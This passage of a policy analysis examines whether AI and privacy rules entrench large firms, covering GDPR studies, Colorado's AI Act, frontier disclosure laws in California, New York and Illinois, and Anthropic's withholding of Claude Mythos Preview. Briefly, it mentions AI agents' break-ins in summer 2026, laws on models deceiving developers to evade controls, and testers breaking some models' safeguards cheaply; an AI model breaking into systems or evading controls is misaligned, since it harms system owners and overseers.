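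Economists usually measure a law's effect by comparing places where it applies with places where it does not, before and after it takes effect. If European investment falls by 10% and American investment rises by 5% over the same months, they attribute the 15-point gap to the law. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains why this method is hard to apply to the GDPR. The law took effect on the same day in nearly all of Europe, so any other shock to the European economy after May 2018 would look like an effect of the law. Many international companies also applied their new privacy practices worldwide, which changed outcomes in the comparison countries.

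### Websites and their suppliers

The clearest evidence of entrenchment concerns the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor counts and social media buttons. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each of these vendors, so an outsider can see which ones a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France. They began with over 375,000 links between sites and vendors.

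One week after the GDPR took effect, sites had cut their links to vendors by 15%, and three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline. Sites mostly dropped small vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Facebook's and Google's services accounted for the increase. The changes were largest in advertising, where links fell by 24% and concentration rose by 25.3%.

Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but in advertising the number of links was still 6% below its earlier level and concentration was 6.3% above it. The rebound is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for a decade and might have risen further without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group for estimating that growth. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have cut back in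 fear of large fines and relaxed when none came. The short-run result is more reliable, because hardly anything else could have caused a drop of that size in two days.

The vendors' own compliance costs may not have been the main cause. A website that shares data with a vendor takes on legal risk, and its owner may trust Google more than a small company to follow the rules, or may think Google's product is better. A law can therefore harm small vendors by making their customers cautious, even if the vendors spend nothing on compliance. The same could happen under use rules for AI, because an employer or bank that is liable for an AI system's decisions has a reason to buy from a large, well-known vendor.

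### Missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger effects. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%.

Their explanation is a version of the fixed-cost model. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue, r, is greater than its development cost, C. The GDPR raises that cost to C′ and, by making targeted advertising harder, reduces expected revenue by d. The developer now launches only if r − d is greater than C′, so apps with modest expected revenue don't get launched.

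The missing apps seem to have included successes as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues found that the smaller groups of apps launched after the GDPR attracted 45.3% less use, relative to the number of Android users, than earlier groups had at the same age. That is almost the same as the fall in launches. If developers could predict success, they would have abandoned only the failures, and total use of new apps would have barely changed. Using a model of consumer demand, Janßen and colleagues also estimated that the value consumers get from apps would fall by 32% in the long run.

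Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and it then carried out the first large purge of outdated apps in its store's ten-year history. The number of apps began to drop in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, with more than 116,000 disappearing in a single day. Apple had always removed old apps from its store, which lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters and had already been shrinking at a similar rate.

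The Oxford objection is convincing about the apps that disappeared. These apps had received fewer updates than the survivors, which Janßen and colleagues took as a sign that their developers did not want to pay for compliance. But a purge of outdated apps would produce the same pattern. Developers in the EU lost 42.1% of their apps over the following year, while those in six distant countries, including Japan and India, lost between 37.7% and 50%. Either the GDPR affected the whole world about equally or something else caused the losses. The vanished apps also accounted for only about 3.3% of use, so their loss was small.

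Google's purge is a much weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because launches also halved in Apple's store. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed, and one in seven had withdrawn one. So the GDPR probably did discourage new apps, but it is uncertain whether it accounts for the whole 47.2% fall. The estimate of a 32% loss to consumers assumes that it does, so it is better read as an upper limit.

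### Venture capital

A law that deters start-up investors can slow innovation even before companies spend money on compliance. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared technology investments in the EU, the United States and other countries from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for EU companies fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. The gap was widest in the first six months, and part of it lasted into 2019. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%.

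Foreign investors cut back the most. Their deals with EU technology firms fell by 22.2% relative to the American trend, compared with 12.1% for investors from the firm's own country. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors better understood how regulators would apply the law. If so, part of the decline came from uncertainty, and that part should have shrunk as the rules became familiar.

The comparison with the United States may overstate Europe's loss. If the GDPR leads an investor to fund a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the gap grows by two deals, although Europe has lost only one. If European investment slowed after May 2018 for other reasons, that would also have widened the gap.

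Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, dealt with the second problem by also checking whether Europe fell further behind in industries that depend heavily on personal data than in industries that don't. A general European slowdown would have hurt both. Funding rounds with American investors and no EU participants fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others. This makes it considerably more likely that the GDPR itself reduced American investment, but the result covers only one kind of deal and cannot confirm the 26.1% figure for all deals.

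### The dispute over the total cost

Johnson concluded that researchers had "largely—though not universally" documented harm to firms, and that smaller firms suffered more. The evidence on innovation was more mixed. Several studies found that the GDPR held back innovation that relies on data, but the law had no apparent effect on the content websites offered.

More recent reviews still disagree, even about what a single study found. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper by the French data protection regulator, cites work by Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente as showing that European technology firms lost "only" 2.1% of their profits and none of their sales. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same figures. Decarolis and Firullo cite the same two economists for a loss of 8% of profits and 2% of sales among all firms exposed to the law. The figures may differ because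 the reviews used different versions of the work or different groups of firms. The choice of figures may also reflect the reviewers' interests, since CNIL is a regulator and Decarolis and Firullo's review received money from Amazon. All of the reviews agree that small firms bore more of the burden.

CNIL fairly points out that most of the research covers online advertising and other digital businesses that depend on personal data, so applying the results to manufacturers or shops would exaggerate the cost. Its argument that critics cannot complain of both high compliance costs and poor enforcement in the same country is weaker, because cautious firms spend money complying with a law that others ignore. In 2018, for example, websites dropped vendors before any regulator had fined the industry.

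Small firms had something like an unofficial exemption from the GDPR because enforcement was uneven. This probably helped some of them, especially those willing to break the law. Decarolis and Firullo report that many small firms did not comply, while regulators watched the largest companies closely. According to Johnson, the seven largest fines by September 2022 had all gone to Amazon, Meta and Google, and most fines were for €10,000 or less.

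These fines also make it hard to see the GDPR as a product of regulatory capture. Rules can entrench large companies that didn't ask for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and finds "an uncomfortable fit" with the evidence. But the EU wrote the law to protect people's rights, and regulators most heavily punished the same companies that gained market share.

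None of this settles whether the GDPR was worth its cost. Company accounts don't show the benefit to people whose data is no longer collected, and few researchers have tried to measure it. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that decline had begun earlier.

### Colorado's AI Act

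Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad American state law on the use of AI in important decisions. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

Developers of such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They had to give their customers information about a system's training data, limits and testing, and tell the attorney general if they learned that it had caused discrimination. Deployers, the law's term for businesses that used the systems, had to take reasonable care too. They needed a risk-management program and a yearly impact assessment. They also had to tell people that AI was involved, explain unfavorable decisions, and offer a chance to correct wrong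 data and appeal to a human. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessment if it met certain conditions, such as not training the system on its own data.

Under that exemption, a company's legal duties increased at the same headcount as under the French labor rules. The increase was probably smaller, because a company could avoid the new duties by not using AI for these decisions. That would protect the company's growth but slow the adoption of AI, which would also hinder innovation.

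Start-up founders and investors objected that the law was vague and expensive. They could not easily tell when software was a "substantial factor" in a decision, and a young company that built a hiring tool and used it on its own applicants would have had the duties of both a developer and a deployer. They also pointed out that discrimination was already illegal. The exemption did not resolve all of these objections, because it relieved small deployers but not small developers.

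Polis had signed the bill with reservations, and within weeks he, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor promised to revise it. They proposed, among other things, focusing on the developers of high-risk systems and sparing smaller companies that only used AI inside software they had bought. This is close to the opposite of what Perault recommends. After trying to regulate use at thousands of businesses, the officials concluded that regulating fewer companies further up the supply chain would be less disruptive.

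Colorado's AI Act never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature could not agree on changes and postponed it to June 30. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). On May 14 a new law, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced it (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026).

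*Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the revision as a shift from the technology itself to the outcomes it produces. That slightly overstates the change, because the first law also applied only to systems used in important decisions. But the new law is narrower, as Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* (2026), and it relies mainly on records, notices and explanations.

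The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) details the new duties in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what its known limits are, what kinds of data they trained it on and how to use it properly. Deployers must notify people before using a system for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, describe the system's role and say how to request a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a business usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

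When a system discriminates, the law also divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. This partly answers Howard's objection that software makers should not be held responsible for what strangers do with their products. It works because the deployer is a bank, landlord or employer that a court can locate and fine.

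As of early December 2026, the new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and industry and advocacy groups are still fighting over the details. The attorney general has to define when a system "materially influences" a decision, and has proposed both a low and a high threshold. That choice will determine how many businesses the law covers. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. Technology companies, banks and other industries also want changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations want stricter rules.

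Crenshaw also complained, rightly, that the state had published no estimate of what compliance would cost businesses. No business has yet had to comply with either version of the law, so there is no Colorado data on what a use rule costs. But the law does show how broad a use rule can be. Employers, landlords, lenders, insurers, schools and hospitals all make the kinds of decisions it covers, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that produce frontier models. If 5,000 businesses each spent $20,000 on compliance, the total would be $100 million, twice what ten frontier developers would spend at $5 million each.

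### From privacy law to AI rules

The GDPR is evidence against the idea that lawmakers can avoid entrenchment by regulating use. It raised concentration among web vendors, at least for a while, and probably discouraged new apps and investment. It had these effects because much of the compliance cost was fixed and the law covered almost every organization that handles personal data. A development rule with those two features would presumably have similar effects. Biden's reporting threshold for biological models, which a training run costing about $140,000 could reach, was closer to such a rule than his threshold for general models.

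Perault could fairly reply that the GDPR and the Colorado law are not the kind of use rule he has in mind. He mostly wants prosecutors to enforce prohibitions, such as the laws against fraud and discrimination. An honest business spends very little to comply with a ban on fake product reviews, because it only has to avoid posting them. The GDPR and the Colorado law instead require procedures, so a business has to pay for assessments, notices and records even if it never harms anyone. Procedures are expensive under development rules too, so much of the dispute over cost is about whether the government should prevent harm in advance or punish it afterward.

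A high threshold protects small AI developers from the direct cost of frontier rules, but the study of web vendors suggests that the rules could still hurt them indirectly. Small vendors lost business because of their customers' decisions. Howard's worry that small firms would lose access to free models also concerns an indirect loss. An exemption for small firms would not prevent either loss.

Privacy law is an imperfect guide to the size of any of these effects. The GDPR restricts the data that advertising businesses sell, so it reduced their revenue as well as raising their costs. A duty to test a frontier model or guard its weights adds a cost but leaves the developer free to sell the same product to the same customers. A rule that delayed or blocked releases would be more like the GDPR in this respect. The main studies also stop in 2018 or 2019, so they cover only the GDPR's early effects,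 when uncertainty was greatest.

Economists also cannot repeat these studies on frontier developers. Johnson and colleagues observed 27,000 websites. With only five to ten companies to compare, each with its own strategy and investors, economists could not separate the effect of a law from everything else that happened that year. The more useful evidence will be how much individual developers spend on compliance, and whether compliance leads them to delay or withhold models.

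## Disclosure laws for large developers in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start to apply in January 2027. All three are development rules, but none requires a model to pass a test or a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing one.

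The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the dilemma for legislators. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which legislators can use when writing later laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Bailey's support carries more weight because his institute is usually wary of regulation, while people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives the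 companies' reports.

### What the laws require

All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. They define a large frontier developer as one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it guards unreleased weights against theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. With each new frontier model,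 it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

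New York and Illinois copied nearly all of this, so the table shows only where the laws differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration | Not required | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
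| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The Illinois column is based on the engrossed bill, which is earlier than the signed act, as published in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The column's start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

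New York's law is a little stricter than California's even where the two look alike. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's reporting period also starts sooner. It begins when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, while California's begins when the company discovers one. In either state, a company that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

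A large developer may not develop a frontier model in New York without a current registration filing, which has to identify the company's owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement resembles a license, but the law does not make registration conditional on approval of the model.

### Small developers and the cost of compliance

These laws are much easier on small firms than SB 1047 would have been. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But in all three laws, civil penalties apply only to large developers. In California, a smaller developer's main legal risk seems to be a lawsuit by an employee it punished for reporting a danger.

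SB 53's definitions also make clear, as SB 1047 did not, that a start-up doesn't take on the duties by cheaply fine-tuning someone else's frontier model. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model.

The statutes do not require companies to report their compliance costs, so those costs have to be estimated from what the statutes require. Major developers were already doing much of the work. The California legislature found that they had voluntarily published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently. If compliance cost $10 million a year, ten times as much as the program in the earlier examples, it would take 2% of revenue at a company just over the $500 million line and 0.1% at one with sales of $10 billion. The smaller company would spend a larger share of its revenue, consistent with the entrenchment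 claim, but it can afford training runs costing more than $100 million.

Anyone who argues that SB 53 drove a start-up out of California, or held one back, has to point to an indirect effect. Howard's worry about losing free models applies less to SB 53 than to SB 1047, because SB 53's only conditions on releasing weights are that the company publish the required documents and follow its own framework. Founders may still fear that stricter laws will follow.

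### SB 53's first year

Companies began publishing their frameworks around the start of 2026. Anthropic released a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, but it denied any breach, reading its framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI's own framework meant, because SB 53 contains no safety standard by which a court could have judged the release.

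The law has a more serious gap in its definition of a critical safety incident. A company must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. It must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and the company wasn't testing for it. If a break-in like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 injures nobody and involves no such deception, SB 53 does not seem to require a report. The statute's section on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that damages property but injures nobody.

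Writing after those break-ins, Ziosi and her co-authors argue that California needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. The state government seems to agree. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent verification and shutdown controls (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

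Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the reporting system works. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary until January 2027. That summary will be anonymized and aggregated, which protects the companies' secrets but makes it harder to learn from any one incident. The office can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

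### Regulating the company

The $500 million revenue test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate whole companies according to what they spend on AI research. A spending trigger avoids the difficulty of defining training compute. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from a saved copy, and someone has to decide whether the extra computing counts. A company near a compute threshold would choose the accounting that kept it below. Regulators would then have to audit its training records, which would be expensive and wouldn't improve safety. SB 53 settles part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but it doesn't mention failed runs or the computing used to write training data.

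A company-based trigger also covers capable models that took little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the company's larger o1 model in mathematics and coding but probably took fewer than 10^26 operations. Some dangers do not come from any particular model, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method, an employee sabotaging the company's security, or executives quietly abolishing an internal safety committee.

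A spending trigger covers a company whatever its tests find, so it doesn't give the company a reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that applying the law instead to any model that shows such capabilities would.

A company could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts can already treat related firms as one in banking and labor law, and with so few frontier developers, such a split would be easy to spot. The state laws address this by counting affiliates' revenue.

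Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a rule that covers only the largest developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier became able to help with biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and doubt that restrictions on who may possess a model would work for long without international cooperation.

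The state laws combine both approaches, but the full duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so the laws have the gaps of each. A company with $20 billion in revenue would have no duties under them if its best model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have only the light duties until its sales met the revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger would cover both companies if each spent that much on research. The revenue test does, however, spare small firms the full duties as more models exceed 10^26 operations.

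By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature would have to pass any change.

### Disclosure without a safety standard

Some critics say SB 53 is too weak. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away safety and liability provisions. Moses points out that current law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and argues that developers' own risk reports underestimate threats and omit important information.

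The duty to follow a published framework makes this worse in one respect. Companies can be fined for skipping specific tests and safeguards they promised, so they have a reason to keep their promises few and vague. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex probably reminded developers' lawyers of that risk. The fines are also small. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and SB 1047 would have allowed penalties many times larger.

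The reply is that publication itself puts pressure on companies. A company that weakens its framework must do so openly and give a reason, and it can't lawfully mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Customers, journalists and rival companies can also compare frameworks. This pressure works best on companies that care about their reputations, and it depends on the disclosures being true.

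Illinois requires each large developer to hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, give the auditor the unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the resulting report. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes it as a check on whether companies meet "their own standards". An auditor could therefore honestly approve a company that followed a weak plan.

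### Later tightening

Opponents of development rules have some reason to suspect that disclosure is only a first step. Within a year of SB 53's signing, Illinois had added audits, and Newsom had asked for recommendations on auditors working inside AI companies. According to Moses, California has also passed two laws on AI audits, though neither requires developers to undergo one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a registry for AI auditors. SB 53 also states that further legislation may become necessary if smaller companies' models pose catastrophic risks.

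The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite replaced a test based on $100 million of computing costs with the revenue test (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). An audit requirement was also dropped during months of negotiation, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the industry heavily influenced.

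A disclosure law probably makes later rules more likely, since its purpose is to find out whether they are needed. This is a drawback for someone who is sure that no evidence could justify stricter rules, but a benefit for anyone less certain, provided that legislators would also relax the rules if the reports showed little danger. The three laws are too new to tell whether legislators would do so.

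### The patchwork objection

Many opponents now object to state laws rather than to regulation itself. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the "regulatory patchwork" of state laws, which he considers costly and self-defeating. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

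But only three of those 150 laws concern frontier models, and they are so similar that the GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the states coordinated them. A developer can write one framework that satisfies New York's wording, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor for Illinois. Having three laws instead of one then mostly adds two registrations and some duplicate paperwork. California and Illinois also bar their cities from adding their own rules on frontier models.

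The states have also prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer can satisfy some state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. The Illinois bill accepts federal compliance for the whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

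Identical wording may still produce different results. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states could measure training compute differently, so that one state would count a model as a frontier model and another would not. The three attorneys general could also disagree about whether the same framework was adequate. These risks are real but much smaller than those created by differences among state laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which cover far more businesses.

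OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted federal rules, now treats the state laws as a model. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls this "reverse federalism", in which states work out a common approach and Congress then adopts it nationally. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* had proposed disclosure rules for only the largest developers. This support fits the claim of regulatory capture, but the laws mostly exempt the small rivals they would supposedly keep out. The companies may gain more from a light national standard that prevents states from passing stricter rules.

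### Attempts at federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. SB 53 became law three months later.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Moses lists California's laws among its targets. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warned companies in August that some state laws might not survive, and that it was unclear whether the option of following federal standards would reduce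 that risk.

The latest attempt in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. It would set up a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). That comes close to Perault's division between development and use, since states could still regulate what people do with AI. But it is an odd way to fix the patchwork of state laws, because it would remove the laws that agree most closely and affect the fewest companies, and leave in place the use rules, which vary more and cover many more businesses.

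Supporters of state laws mostly accept that Congress should eventually set the rules for catastrophic risks, and the dispute is over when federal rules should replace state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that states should keep their full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong framework, because earlier preemption could leave the country with no binding rules. As of early December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act, and Congress had not overridden any of the three state laws.

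## Claude Mythos and users the law cannot deter

California's SB 53 sets no safety standard for releasing a model, so a company that trains a dangerous one largely decides for itself whether to sell it. Anthropic faced that decision in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic chose not to offer the model to the public.

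The case is difficult for the "regulating math" argument. A use rule already covers the harm Anthropic was worried about, since breaking into computers has been a federal crime for decades. But many of the people who attack computers have little to fear from American courts.

### What the model could do

Some software flaws let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them, and worked out how to exploit many, without human guidance.

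One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers of these programs have since fixed the flaws, which is good evidence that they were real.

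In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got about halfway on average. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company.

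The security firm AISLE, which sells its own AI tools, gave smaller models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, and the models spotted several of them. This suggests that part of the ability was already widespread, but showing a model the right piece of code removes much of the work. An attacker could have pointed Mythos Preview at a whole operating system. The two findings together suggest that Mythos Preview's main advance was doing the entire job with little help, which matters most for attackers who lack skill or staff.

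### Who got access

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

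Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, and perhaps to be less careful with them. It wanted its partners to find and fix flaws before that happened. In the system card, a report on the model's tests, the company said it withheld the model because of the "large increase in capabilities".

Anthropic's choice of partners made sense for security, because a fix to Windows or Linux protects a great many people. But it also gave some of the world's largest companies early access to a powerful model that their smaller competitors could not buy. So withholding a model can favor established firms even if no regulator is involved.

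By late June 2026 Anthropic had released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as configurations of the same model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In October Anthropic expanded a program that lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions, with three levels of access depending on their work. It kept the split between Fable and Mythos in version 5.2, released in November.

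Anthropic did all this without a law requiring it, as a supporter of the "regulating math" argument could fairly point out, but other companies need not be as careful. In July 2026 testers attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The four models may not have been equally dangerous. Still, an attacker turned away by one company can try another, so one developer's caution protects the public only while its rivals lack the same capability or guard it equally well.

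### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors for deciding when society should rely on making people pay for harm afterward and when it should require precautions in advance. They are who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether that person would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to administer. Shavell (1983) set them out in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984.

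The developer usually knows the most about a frontier model. Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do by testing it, and a regulator could not have known this in advance. This favors liability, because a developer that knows the risks and expects to pay for the harm can choose sensible precautions without detailed instructions. The government may know more about one part of the risk, how foreign states attack computers, because intelligence agencies study it.

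Rules set in advance have an advantage over lawsuits when attackers can't pay for the harm they cause. A person with a laptop and a modest bank account could do far more damage than a court could recover from them. Attackers may also escape a lawsuit altogether, because they hide their identities and many work from countries that will not hand them over. Some work for governments, and Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. It estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year. If that rough figure is anywhere near right, existing criminal law leaves a great deal of harm undeterred.

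Administrative costs are harder to judge. A liability system spends money on a case only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to keep checking precautions, even at companies that would never have caused harm. But there are only five to ten American frontier developers, so checking them would cost much less than supervising everyone who uses their models.

Shavell thought the law in the 1980s broadly followed these factors. Courts handled most ordinary accidents through liability, while governments directly regulated activities with serious risks to health or the environment. AI-assisted hacking seems closer to the second group, mainly because attackers cannot pay and are hard to catch. Ordinary uses of AI in banking or hiring are closer to the first, since a bank has assets, an address and a reputation.

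### A safeguard that nobody has a reason to buy

If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody will use a model to cause $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.2% would reduce the expected harm to $2 million a year. Society should want this safeguard, because it would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year for $2 million.

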